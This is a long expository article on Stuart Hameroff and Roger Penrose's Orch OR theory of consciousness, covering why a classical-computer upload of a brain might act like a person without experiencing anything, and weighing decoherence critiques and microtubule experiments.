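# Stuart Hameroff's argument that uploading a mind to a classical computer would not transfer consciousness

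## Mind uploading and Hameroff's theory of consciousness

Mind uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to another physical system, usually a computer. Its advocates expect a good enough computer model of someone's brain to be conscious. Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, holds that consciousness comes from quantum events inside brain cells. On this view, a model running on a classical computer (an ordinary digital machine, whose bits are always either 0 or 1) could behave like the person and experience nothing. At a 2013 conference that both men attended, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a prominent advocate of uploading, made a point of calling Hameroff's theory totally wrong, according to Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff* (2013).

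### Whole brain emulation and functionalism

The usual plan for uploading is whole brain emulation, for which *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) provides a roadmap. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. The engineers would not need to understand the intelligence they were copying.

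Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail." They contrast it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably make one up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. It is not yet known how much detail an emulation needs. They work with the electrical activity of single neurons, the connections between them and some molecular labels, and they allow that individual molecules might turn out to matter. They leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious.

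The hope that reproducing a mind's behavior would also reproduce its experience rests on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. For a functionalist, a state is pain because of what causes it (such as a burn) and what it causes (such as a flinch, a complaint, or a wish for it to stop). If a state of a computer model has all the same causes and effects, the model is in pain. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano reasons similarly in a passage that appears in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019). He says that simulating a brain in enough detail duplicates the person's mind, memories, emotions and personality, and that no law of physics prevents this.

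For uploading to work, according to a text on the website of the Brain Preservation Foundation, the brain would need a "clean digital abstraction layer," perhaps consisting of the neurons, their wiring and the approximate strengths of their synapses. That layer would have to hold everything relevant to consciousness, with the molecules underneath contributing at most some thermal noise. Many technical people assume something like this. In *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016) writes that his colleagues' default answer to the title question is "obviously yes," with an exception for anyone who believes Penrose and Hameroff about microtubules.

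### From anesthesia to microtubules

Hameroff came to the subject through anesthesia. Anesthetic gases remove consciousness but spare much of the brain's nonconscious activity, so it is reasonable to look for the source of consciousness in whatever they act on. Hameroff's candidate is the microtubule, a hollow protein cylinder about 25 nanometers wide, built from units called tubulin. Microtubules are part of the cell's internal skeleton, and neurons contain many of them. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, Hameroff (2014) traces his interest in them to the early 1970s, when he was a medical student working in a cancer laboratory and watched them pull chromosomes apart in dividing cells. Biologists knew that microtubules support the cell and serve as tracks for transporting material, and Hameroff suspected that they also process information.

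Hameroff at first proposed that the tubulin proteins in neurons process ordinary, classical information. If each of a neuron's billion or so tubulins switched between two states ten million times a second, a single neuron would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second. AI researchers at the time used the same number for the entire brain, based on 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand synapses each and a hundred signals a second at each synapse. Had Hameroff stopped there, his only objection to uploading would have been that it needs far more computing power, which more powerful computers would eventually have provided.

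Then somebody asked Hameroff how this extra computation would explain feelings, and he had no answer. The same person told him to read *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) by Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist, who had proposed a mechanism for consciousness but had not identified a brain structure where it could occur. Hameroff wrote to him, and they met in Oxford in the autumn of 1992. They went on to develop the theory of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In this theory, consciousness consists of quantum events, organized by microtubules, in which a superposition collapses. A superposition is a quantum state that combines several possible states or locations.

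### Gödel, computation and collapse

Penrose's half of the theory begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence." Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Penrose points out that a mathematician who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, even though the system cannot prove it. Any algorithm for producing mathematical proofs is a system of this kind. He concludes that no algorithm captures what the mathematician does, and that understanding, which he counts as an aspect of consciousness, is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce it, however fast the machine.

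The standard objection is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a program can prove that conditional statement too. Since people cannot be certain that the rules behind their own reasoning are consistent, they may have no advantage over the machine.

If Penrose is right, physics must contain something non-computable for brains to use. On Inner Cosmos' *Is consciousness related to quantum physics?* (2025), he recalled ruling out Newton's mechanics, general relativity and Schrödinger's equation, which describes how a superposition develops over time, because all three are computable. Schrödinger's equation does not describe collapse, the step at which a superposition gives way to one definite outcome, so he placed the non-computable element there. Textbook quantum mechanics makes that outcome random, and a computer with a supply of random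 numbers could more or less imitate it. Penrose therefore needs the choice of outcome to be neither random nor computable.

Objective reduction (OR) is Penrose's proposal that a superposition collapses by itself, without needing an observer, once it reaches a threshold set by gravity. In Orch OR, the right kind of collapse is the conscious event, whereas some early quantum physicists thought that a conscious observer causes the collapse. Lajos Diósi had earlier worked out a similar gravitational scheme, and a reader could accept gravitational collapse while rejecting everything that Orch OR adds to it. The threshold determines roughly when a collapse happens, but not which outcome results. To explain the outcome, Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, a long review of their theory, appeal to "some non-computational new physics," for which they give no equation. This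 is a large gap, since non-computability was the reason for bringing in collapse.

### What orchestration adds

Microtubules are the proposed site of the superposition. Penrose thought their small size, tubular shape and symmetry gave a superposition a better chance of surviving there than in a nerve signal, though whether it survives has to be tested by experiment. In the 2014 version of the theory, electron clouds along rows of tubulins can align in one of two directions or in a superposition of both. This makes them qubits, units of quantum information that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses shape the superposition, which then develops as a quantum computation while the neuron adds up its inputs. The collapse leaves the tubulins in definite states that influence whether the neuron fires, so the conscious event affects behavior.

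If gravity collapses superpositions, it does so everywhere, in chairs as well as in brains, which poses a difficulty for the theory. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that every such collapse carries a bit of experience, which they call "proto-conscious." This experience has no content and no connection to anything before or after it. They treat it as a basic feature of the world, possibly as fundamental as mass or electric charge, rather than deriving it from anything simpler. A reader who finds this assumption unacceptable has little reason to pursue the theory further.

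Orchestration separates a conscious moment from these proto-conscious events. Most superpositions quickly become entangled with the matter around them, which then supplies most of the displaced mass. As a result, they reach the threshold early, and the disorder of the surroundings determines the outcome, masking any non-computable influence. For a conscious moment, the superposition must be organized so that it carries and processes information, and it must avoid decoherence (the loss of a usable superposition through contact with the surroundings) until it reaches the threshold on its own. Hameroff suggested the word "orchestration". He pictured synaptic inputs tuning the microtubules through attached proteins, as frets tune a guitar. Elsewhere he has compared proto-conscious events to the noise of musicians tuning up before playing Brahms.

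### The threshold formula

The average time a superposition lasts before it collapses is

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where τ is the collapse time and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass in the superposition. For an object in two places at once, imagine two copies lying exactly on top of each other. E_G is the energy it would take to pull one copy out to its actual distance against the gravity of the other. The more mass the superposition displaces, the larger E_G is and the sooner the collapse comes. Hameroff and Penrose reckon that an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse almost instantly.

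In the original version of Orch OR, the collapse time matched a rhythm that electrodes pick up from the brain. Gamma waves at 40 cycles a second suggest one conscious moment every 25 milliseconds. Dividing ħ by 0.025 seconds gives an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. (Hameroff and Penrose at one point put the figure for this case at 10⁻²⁹ joules, which does not agree with their own formula.)

This is around a trillion times smaller than the thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature, and critics have asked how so little energy could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G is an uncertainty in energy that determines how long the superposition lasts, and that it does not exert a force on anything.

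The energy needed for a collapse determines how much of the brain must take part. The shifting electron clouds move atomic nuclei, which hold most of an atom's mass, by about the width of a nucleus. One carbon nucleus displaced that far contributes about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a 25-millisecond collapse takes some 4 × 10¹⁴ of them. Hameroff and Penrose put this at 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. They then assume that one tubulin in a thousand takes part, by analogy with superconductors, in which only a small fraction of the components are in the quantum state. That gives 20,000 neurons, which agrees with other researchers' independent estimate that a conscious event involves tens of thousands. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the one-in-a-thousand share is a guess, and a different guess would change the number of neurons in proportion.

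A collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds, a ten-millionth of a second, needs an E_G of about 10⁻²⁷ joules, or 250,000 times more.

### Faster collapses and beats

The 2014 review nevertheless moved toward these faster events. Keeping a quantum state isolated in a warm brain would be much easier for a ten-millionth of a second than for 25 milliseconds. Anirban Bandyopadhyay, a physicist in Japan, had also reported that single microtubules resonate at megahertz frequencies, or millions of cycles a second. In the old scheme, it is also hard to see how collapses could keep up a steady 40-hertz rhythm, since τ is only an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the collapses would come at irregular intervals.

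Beats are meant to supply the rhythm instead. When two musical notes are slightly out of tune, the listener hears one note that swells and fades at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. A quantum state of energy E oscillates at the frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant. In a superposition of two states with slightly different energies E₁ and E₂, the probability of finding the system in one location or the other similarly rises and falls at the much lower frequency |E₁ − E₂|/h. In the review's example, vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz give a beat of 40 hertz.

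For this to help, Hameroff and Penrose had to change what a collapse does. In the original scheme it selects one of two locations, while in the extended one it turns the quantum oscillation into a classical oscillation at the beat frequency, and the moment of collapse determines only the timing of the peaks. Many such collapses would all show the same frequency, like violinists playing one note without keeping exactly in step. The collapse can therefore be much faster than the oscillation it produces.

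The beat proposal requires a much larger E_G. For an even faster collapse, in 10⁻⁸ seconds, Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a billion neurons would have to take part, about one percent of the brain. This estimate counts every tubulin in those cells, while the earlier one counted one in a thousand. They describe their numbers as "extremely rough" and the beat idea as tentative. The idea also makes the theory less constrained. In the older version, the brain's rhythm determined the collapse time, which determined how much tissue had to take part. With beats, the rhythm depends on a difference of four parts in a million between the frequencies of two vibrations, and nothing in the proposal explains why that difference should come to 40 hertz rather than 4 or 4,000.

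## Why a classical copy would behave but not experience

If Orch OR is true, the case against uploading to a classical computer takes four steps:

1. Conscious experience consists of orchestrated collapses in microtubules.
2. A classical computer can calculate a description of those collapses, but the calculation does not make them happen.
3. Intelligent behavior does not require them.
4. A classical emulation could therefore act like the person and experience nothing.

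Hameroff links experience to collapse in all his work with Penrose. He also claims that behavior can occur without experience, most plainly in the Lifeboat Foundation blog post *A lifeboat for consciousness* (2009) and the discussion beneath it. There he told a reader that consciousness is "an added feature of some sort" and depends on quantum effects that intelligence does not need. The step about describing collapses and the conclusion about emulations are inferences from the theory.

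Hameroff seems never to have stated that conclusion outright. On the podcast episode Eye on AI's *Stuart Hameroff* (2024), he argued that experience requires quantum processes and cannot come from computation alone, but the episode's description and list of topics do not mention uploading. He came closer on another podcast, *Quantum Consciousness, Microtubules & the Brain*, where he mocked the promise that "all you rich people can download your consciousness and live forever", but his complaint there was a different one, that AI researchers had underestimated the brain's computing power. An interviewer drew the stronger conclusion for him on the Lifeboat Foundation website, writing that if Hameroff is right, the promise of uploaded minds rests on "a category error we have not yet caught." Hameroff does not object to uploading itself. In 2013 he gave a talk on doing it by quantum teleportation,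 as Dambrot reported in *The world according to Itskov* (2013).

### Describing a collapse and undergoing one

A computer model of a storm calculates rainfall without producing rain. If experience is a physical event, as Orch OR holds, a model of a brain likewise calculates experiences without producing them. On Penrose's view, quantum states would collapse in the computer's chips, as they do in chairs. But nothing organizes those collapses, and they would be much the same whether the machine was emulating a person or adding up invoices.

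Functionalists answer that a good enough model of some things is the real thing. A computer model of a pocket calculator, for example, really adds. If having a pain is more like adding than like raining, a computer that performs all the right steps has the pain. The weather comparison cannot settle the matter, because it persuades only people who already think of experience as a physical event rather than a kind of processing. Hameroff's argument therefore depends almost entirely on its opening claim that experience consists of collapses.

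Panu Horsmalahti, who commented on the 2009 post, disputed that claim. He wrote that experience might not depend on quantum physics even if the brain does. Quantum effects could just help the brain compute, and a classical computer can imitate a quantum computation, though sometimes only very slowly. Hameroff had already listed signs of quantum effects in the brain, such as ion channels that open almost simultaneously when a neuron fires, and gamma waves too closely synchronized for nerve signals to explain. Neither rules out Horsmalahti's objection, since a brain could use quantum effects for everything except consciousness. Hameroff's third example, that anesthetic gases act through quantum forces, is at least related to consciousness, because anesthetics remove experience.

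### Cognition without consciousness

In the same post, Hameroff discusses philosophical zombies, beings that behave like conscious people but have no experience. The philosopher David Chalmers, who made the idea famous, imagines a zombie physically identical to a person and asks whether one is possible even in principle. A classical copy differs physically from a person because it has no microtubules, so Hameroff can deny that it is conscious without believing that an exact physical duplicate could lack consciousness.

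Hameroff's everyday example is his drive to work. On a familiar road he daydreams and is not really conscious of the traffic, yet he remains "a perfectly safe driver." When a horn sounds, he becomes aware of the road again and takes conscious control. He notices something similar in his patients, who act purposefully but blankly very briefly after waking from anesthesia. He thinks experience can also occur without intelligence, as in an overwhelming toothache. Another reader, Neil McEwan, doubted this, arguing that any animal able to feel pain has at least a primitive nervous system at work. Hameroff replied that even molluscs could have some experience without much intelligence. His argument about uploading, though, depends only on whether intelligence can occur without experience.

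Anesthesia provides more controlled evidence. On *Quantum Consciousness, Microtubules & the Brain*, Hameroff described experiments by Earl Miller's group at MIT in which a monkey receives the same stimulus several times and then an unexpected one. When the monkey is unconscious under anesthesia, its brain still detects the unexpected stimulus, and the response still travels from the back of the brain toward the front. The signals that normally travel the other way, carrying the brain's predictions, disappear.

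These cases show that some processing continues without consciousness, which few neuroscientists would dispute, but not that everything a person does could continue without it. The daydreaming driver is conscious of the daydream throughout, and may be faintly aware of the road but forget it at once. The anesthetized monkey registers a surprise but does not act on it. Hameroff wrote in 2009 that patients under anesthesia are not zombies, because they lack cognition as well as consciousness. On the podcast, however, he described anesthesia as blocking consciousness while "sparing everything else." The 2009 description seems more accurate, since people under general anesthesia cannot hold a conversation.

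Computers are a better example. "We have excellent AI cognitive systems now, but not conscious systems," Hameroff told Horsmalahti, and on the podcast he said that language models had not changed his mind. These programs show that much intelligent behavior does not require microtubules. But Hameroff infers from his theory that they experience nothing, so their lack of experience cannot also be evidence for the theory. An emulation would also have to behave like one particular person, which is much more specific than behaving intelligently.

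Horsmalahti also objected that nobody can detect experience separately from intelligence. Hameroff agreed that nobody can do so now, but hoped that a light signal from the retina, called a photon echo, might one day offer a way to observe the conscious mind. Without some such method, an observer could not tell whether a perfect copy had experiences.

### The separate argument about computing power

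Hameroff's older objection to AI researchers concerns only how much computing power is needed. They estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, while he estimates between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ for a single neuron, counting changes of state in tubulins as operations.

The range comes from two revisions. In Hameroff's models from the 1980s, each neuron had ten million tubulins that switched a billion times a second. By 2009, he had cut the total number of switches per second a hundredfold because of evidence that tubulins switch more slowly. In *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, Hameroff (2012) returned to the original total by counting a billion tubulins in each neuron.

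| Estimate | Tubulins per neuron | Changes of state per second | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, counting synaptic signals | not counted | not counted | 10⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| Hameroff, 1980s | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Hameroff, 2009 | 10⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Hameroff, 2012 | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ |

The highest of these figures would make an emulation 10¹¹ times more demanding than AI researchers expected. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would need about 73 extra years to catch up.

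The figures may be too high. When Hameroff presented the 10²⁵ estimate at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that brains have no basic unit of operation to count, and that one computer may need thousands of steps to do what another does in one. A tubulin can change state without doing anything an emulation needs to copy. Hameroff also suggests in the 2012 paper that microtubules may store information in spiral pathways through many tubulins, and notes that this would reduce their capacity. He adds that a finer level of processing inside neurons, by itself, "would still be algorithmic and deterministic" and would not fully explain consciousness. His objection to classical copies therefore depends on collapse, whatever the correct number of operations is.

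### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has a well-known argument that silicon could be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. They continue, one neuron at a time, until the whole brain is silicon. Since each chip does its neuron's job, the patient behaves the same way throughout.

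If the silicon brain experiences nothing, the patient's experience must have either vanished all at once or faded during the replacement. If it vanished, replacing a single neuron took her from full consciousness to none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, at some stage she saw a dull red and sincerely insisted that it was bright. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that the silicon brain would be as conscious as the original.

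Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers the fading qualia argument the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but he does not accept it. He doubts that the right organization would be enough for consciousness if the parts were beer cans and string, or people with walkie-talkies. Eric Schwitzgebel, in a post on Downes.ca (2024), also rejects the argument. He adapts a criticism that he and David Udell made of fellow philosopher Susan Schneider's "chip test," in which a person gradually swaps neurons for chips and checks for any loss of consciousness. The chips must produce all the same outputs as the neurons, including those that move the patient's mouth, so the patient would report no change whether or not there had been one.

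Hameroff does not appear to have answered Chalmers's argument directly. His theory suggests two possible answers, and they are incompatible.

Hameroff could accept that experience would fade as chips replaced neurons. In his view, consciousness takes place in a neuron's cell body and dendrites (the branches that receive signals), and the firing "just reports the result." A chip that reproduced only the firing would leave consciousness out. Suppose 20,000 neurons take part in a conscious event every 25 milliseconds, and no others can join in. Under the collapse formula, replacing half of them would halve E_G and double the time each collapse takes, so the patient would have 20 conscious moments a second instead of 40. Each moment would also be half as intense, because Hameroff makes intensity proportional to E_G. With only 200 of the original neurons left, a superposition would have to survive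 for 2.5 seconds to reach the threshold, and decoherence would very likely destroy it first.

Hameroff has also suggested that time seems to slow down when conscious moments come faster, as in a car accident. If so, the half-replaced patient should feel that the world has sped up, while her chips make her say that everything seems normal. This is the kind of error Chalmers finds implausible. Orch OR gives a physical reason for it, which may be enough to persuade someone who already has grounds to believe the theory.

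The other answer is that no chip could do a neuron's job. In the standard model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a fixed threshold, which a chip could easily imitate. The 2012 paper cites recordings by Naundorf and colleagues from awake animals, in which the threshold varied widely from one firing to the next. Hameroff proposes that the threshold is adjusted by an "x-factor", which he identifies as quantum computation in the microtubules of many neurons joined by direct electrical connections called gap junctions. The variation could have more ordinary causes, such as the neuron's recent activity. But if Hameroff is right, and the outcome of a quantum collapse is non-computable, a classical chip will sometimes fire when the neuron would not have. The patient's behavior would then change as the surgery went on, and Chalmers could no longer assume that it stays the same.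 For the same reason, a classical emulation of the whole brain would not behave quite like the person either.

### Does consciousness change what a person does?

Hameroff wants consciousness to have effects. His 2012 paper defends free will against the view, quoted from Thomas Huxley, that people are "merely helpless spectators" of their own behavior. The defense relies on the non-computable outcome of each collapse. On *Quantum Consciousness, Microtubules & the Brain*, he compared this to a crooked roulette wheel that favors one result because of something "intrinsic to the universe." The neuroscientist Michael Wiest also argues, in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), that a quantum theory of microtubules gives consciousness a causal role.

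Hameroff argues that quantum collapses in the brain influence a person's choices and that their outcomes are not purely random. A classical copy would lack whatever biases those outcomes, so its choices should sometimes differ from the person's. This conflicts with the claim that intelligent behavior does not require collapses, at least if that behavior includes everything the person does.

If collapses instead make no difference to behavior, a classical copy could behave exactly like the original, but consciousness would have no effects. A person's complaint of toothache would have nothing to do with feeling it, since the copy would make the same complaint and feel nothing. Hameroff would also have to give up his account of how life began. He suggested on the podcast that feelings were present from the start and that organisms behave as they do because it feels good, which would be impossible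 if feelings had no effects.

Timing experiments provide some support for the view that consciousness has no effects. When people choose when to move a finger, electrical activity builds up in the brain for about 800 milliseconds before the movement. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked his subjects to note when they consciously decided to move, and they reported deciding only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Many researchers concluded that the brain had already begun the action and that the feeling of deciding came too late to cause it.

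Hameroff answers that a collapse can send quantum information backward in time, so that the later decision helps cause the earlier activity. He cites studies in which people's skin responded to disturbing pictures half a second to two seconds before the pictures appeared, and experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which other researchers have tried to replicate, with mixed results. This is weak support for such a radical idea. Hameroff also accepts that quantum information traveling backward cannot carry an ordinary signal by itself. Yet he suggests that it adds to the E_G of an earlier superposition, perhaps making that superposition collapse sooner. If that collapse then causes neurons to fire, an ordinary signal seems to have traveled backward in time.

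If collapses do affect behavior, their non-computability alone does not determine how much a classical copy would differ from the person. For any finite record of behavior, including that of a whole human life, some program could reproduce it, if only by listing the actions in order. If Penrose is right, no general method could calculate from a brain scan what the person would do in every situation, but a copy might still match the person for years by luck.

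A copy also doesn't have to match the person action for action. The same person might choose differently on another day, so an emulation could reasonably count as a success if it always did something the person might well have done. Suppose its designers replaced the non-computable influence with random numbers. If the influence has no recognizable pattern, friends would never notice the substitution, but then it is hard to see how the influence gives the person any more control than chance would. Hameroff, however, speaks of Platonic values built into the structure of the universe, which guide a mindful person toward doing the right thing. In that case, the copy should gradually show worse judgment than the original, and people who knew the person well might notice.

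Hameroff's account of driving to work suggests how a classical copy might behave. It could drive the familiar road, where he thinks consciousness plays no part, but it might make mistakes when a horn sounds and he would take conscious control. In 2009 he wrote only that people without consciousness could appear "more-or-less normal to outside observers," which allows for such mistakes.

Penrose is less willing than Hameroff to separate intelligence from consciousness. In a University of Oxford podcast, he said he does not think a computer could ever replicate the conscious aspects of the human mind, but he did not extend this claim to unconscious activity. If his argument from Gödel is right, a classical copy of a mathematician should eventually fail at mathematics. A copy that never fell short of the original in judgment or understanding would therefore be a problem for Penrose's argument,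 and also for Hameroff's account of free will.

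## Does the brain do what the argument needs?

Hameroff's argument that a classical copy of a mind would not be conscious depends on three claims: microtubules sustain superpositions long enough in a warm brain, gravity collapses those superpositions as Penrose proposes, and the collapses either are experience or produce it. Most experiments so far concern microtubules and anesthetics. Even if they succeeded completely, they would not show that gravity causes collapse, and proof that it does would not show that the collapses involve experience.

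### How long a superposition could last

Warm, wet surroundings usually destroy superpositions very quickly, so engineers often cool quantum devices to extremely low temperatures. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly this would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, those ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and a collision with a single ion or water molecule would reveal where they were, ending the superposition. Tegmark found that the superposition would last 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

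For microtubules, he considered a kink, a small charged disturbance that travels along the tube, in a superposition of two places. It would last for a time

t ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s)

where s is the distance between the two places, N is the number of unit charges in the kink, and a is the distance to the nearest ion, which has mass m. (T is the temperature, q is the charge of an electron, and k and ε₀ are physical constants.) With about a thousand charges, and a separation at least as wide as the microtubule, t comes to about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take at least a hundredth of a second, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system.

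In a 2002 reply, *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but said that Orch OR does not need them to be. Their main correction was to s, the distance between the two superposed positions of an atomic nucleus. In Orch OR, this distance is only about the width of the nucleus, some ten million times less than Tegmark had assumed. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with a positive and a negative end, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. These changes gave a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

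That would be long enough for the ten-millionth-of-a-second collapses in the 2014 version of the theory, but not for the 25-millisecond collapses in the original. To reach 10 to 100 milliseconds, Hagan and colleagues supposed that bundles of microtubules are surrounded by a gel of another protein, actin. They supposed that this gel orders the nearby water and keeps disturbances hundreds of nanometers away.

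Even the shorter estimate looks optimistic. It uses the dipole of a single tubulin, but a conscious moment is supposed to involve billions of tubulins, and the formula gives shorter times for larger dipoles. In the 2014 version, the superposed states also differ in the positions of their electron clouds. Electrons are much lighter than nuclei and shift much farther, and their charge affects passing ions.

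Hagan and colleagues also noticed that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what physicists observe. Their own version of the formula has the same fault, which is a reason to distrust both results. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber dispute parts of the reply and reject Tegmark's broader conclusion that the brain cannot use quantum states, but they still find Orch OR incompatible with decoherence.

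Tegmark's other argument does not depend on the exact times. If different patterns of firing go with different experiences, whatever produces experience must exchange information with neurons, and that contact would destroy its superposition. Hagan and colleagues answer that the gel dissolves between quantum computations, letting information in and out. In the original theory, the gel would have to form and dissolve about 40 times a second.

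### What the qubit is made of

The chemist Jeffrey Reimers and his colleagues objected that nobody can say how long a qubit lasts without first saying what it is. In early versions of Orch OR, each tubulin switched between two shapes, and a process called Fröhlich condensation, in which many parts vibrate in step, was supposed to keep the tubulins coherent. According to *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013), the change of shape would be an irreversible chemical reaction, the condensate would be "extremely incoherent," and parts of the system would have to be hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227°C).

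Hameroff and Penrose dropped the shape-switching qubit and suggested electric dipoles, magnetic dipoles or nuclear spins instead. Reimers and colleagues reply that these electric dipoles are momentary fluctuations, whereas a qubit needs two definite states. They add that quantum processes that involve moving electrons usually lose coherence within 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Coherence would have to last nearly a billion times longer than the upper end of this range for the original theory, and about 3,000 times longer for a collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds.

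| Source of the figure | What is in superposition | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | A charged kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Reimers and colleagues | Electrons in molecules generally | 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin without shielding | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Microtubules shielded by gel and water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
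| Needed by the original Orch OR | Tubulins in thousands of neurons | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Needed by the 2014 version | Tubulins in many more neurons | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Adams and Petruccione report in *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) that Hameroff and Penrose answered this group's criticisms by pointing to the resonances that Bandyopadhyay found in single microtubules. Resonance alone does not show that anything is in a superposition, since a guitar string resonates too. Adams and Petruccione think the decoherence objection may have weakened, because plants seem to benefit from quantum effects in photosynthesis. They give more weight to other evidence, such as how tubulins are arranged in the microtubule wall. The theory favors one arrangement, but mouse brains mostly have another. The theory's defenders answer that only some microtubules need the right arrangement.

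### Energy moving through microtubules

No experiment has shown the kind of superposition that Orch OR requires. The best-known laboratory result comes from *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (Kalra, Benny and colleagues, 2022), by a Princeton group with Hameroff and Penrose among the coauthors. The group assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin and shone ultraviolet light on them. Tryptophan, one of the amino acids in tubulin, absorbs this light and glows for a few billionths of a second. The group also attached a dye to some of the tubulins that takes up the energy and cuts the glow short. If energy can travel between tryptophans, more of it reaches the dye and the glow fades sooner.

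The team calculated from the fading at different dye concentrations that energy travels about 6.6 nanometers in a microtubule and 4 in loose tubulin. The standard theory of how energy hops between molecules predicted at most 2.3 nanometers in a microtubule. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the measured distance in microtubules to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometers, respectively.

Supporters of Orch OR take this as evidence of quantum coherence. Ma and Wang (2026), reviewing the field in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, also find coherence the more natural interpretation. But Kalra and colleagues themselves describe the energy as diffusing, or hopping at random. They suggest that the standard theory may be too crude for molecules packed so closely, and that overlapping electron clouds may help the energy move. Either could explain the extra distance without a lasting superposition.

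The distance is also less than the length of one tubulin, about 8 nanometers, whereas Orch OR needs a single quantum state to extend through thousands of neurons. The experiment measured how far energy traveled, not how long a superposition survived. Kalra and colleagues think living things are unlikely to use the effect.

In a later experiment, Babcock and colleagues found signs of superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together, in networks of tryptophan in microtubules at room temperature. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, call this "decisive experimental evidence" that microtubules can support collective quantum effects, and note that the effect grows stronger in larger structures. The result does count against the view that warm proteins cannot support large-scale quantum effects. But superradiance makes molecules give up their energy sooner, so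 it is not evidence of a long-lasting quantum state.

It is also uncertain how widely the energy is shared in a superposition. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, point out that energy may have some chance of being at either of two tryptophans without being in a superposition of both. They recommend stricter measures that distinguish these two cases.

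Ma and Wang consider 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds a reasonable range for how long coherence lasts in microtubules, partly because an experiment found an excited state that lasted 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a molecule can stay excited long after any superposition has gone, so the lifetime of the excited state does not show how long coherence lasts.

### Rats that took longer to lose consciousness

If isoflurane causes unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might interfere with that effect. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this idea in Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College. Eight male rats breathed isoflurane in several sessions before and after an injection of epothilone B, a stabilizer that reaches the brain. The researchers turned each rat on its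 back and counted it as unconscious if it could not get all four paws back on the ground within 30 seconds. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

After the drug, seven of the eight rats took longer on average to lose consciousness. The average delay across all eight was 69 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. When the researchers left out eight unusual readings, all from sessions after the drug, the interval fell to 13 to 43 seconds.

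The drug sessions always came second, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this tolerance could add at most 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which is too little to explain a delay of 69 seconds. But tolerance could explain most or all of the smaller delay that remains when the unusual readings are excluded.

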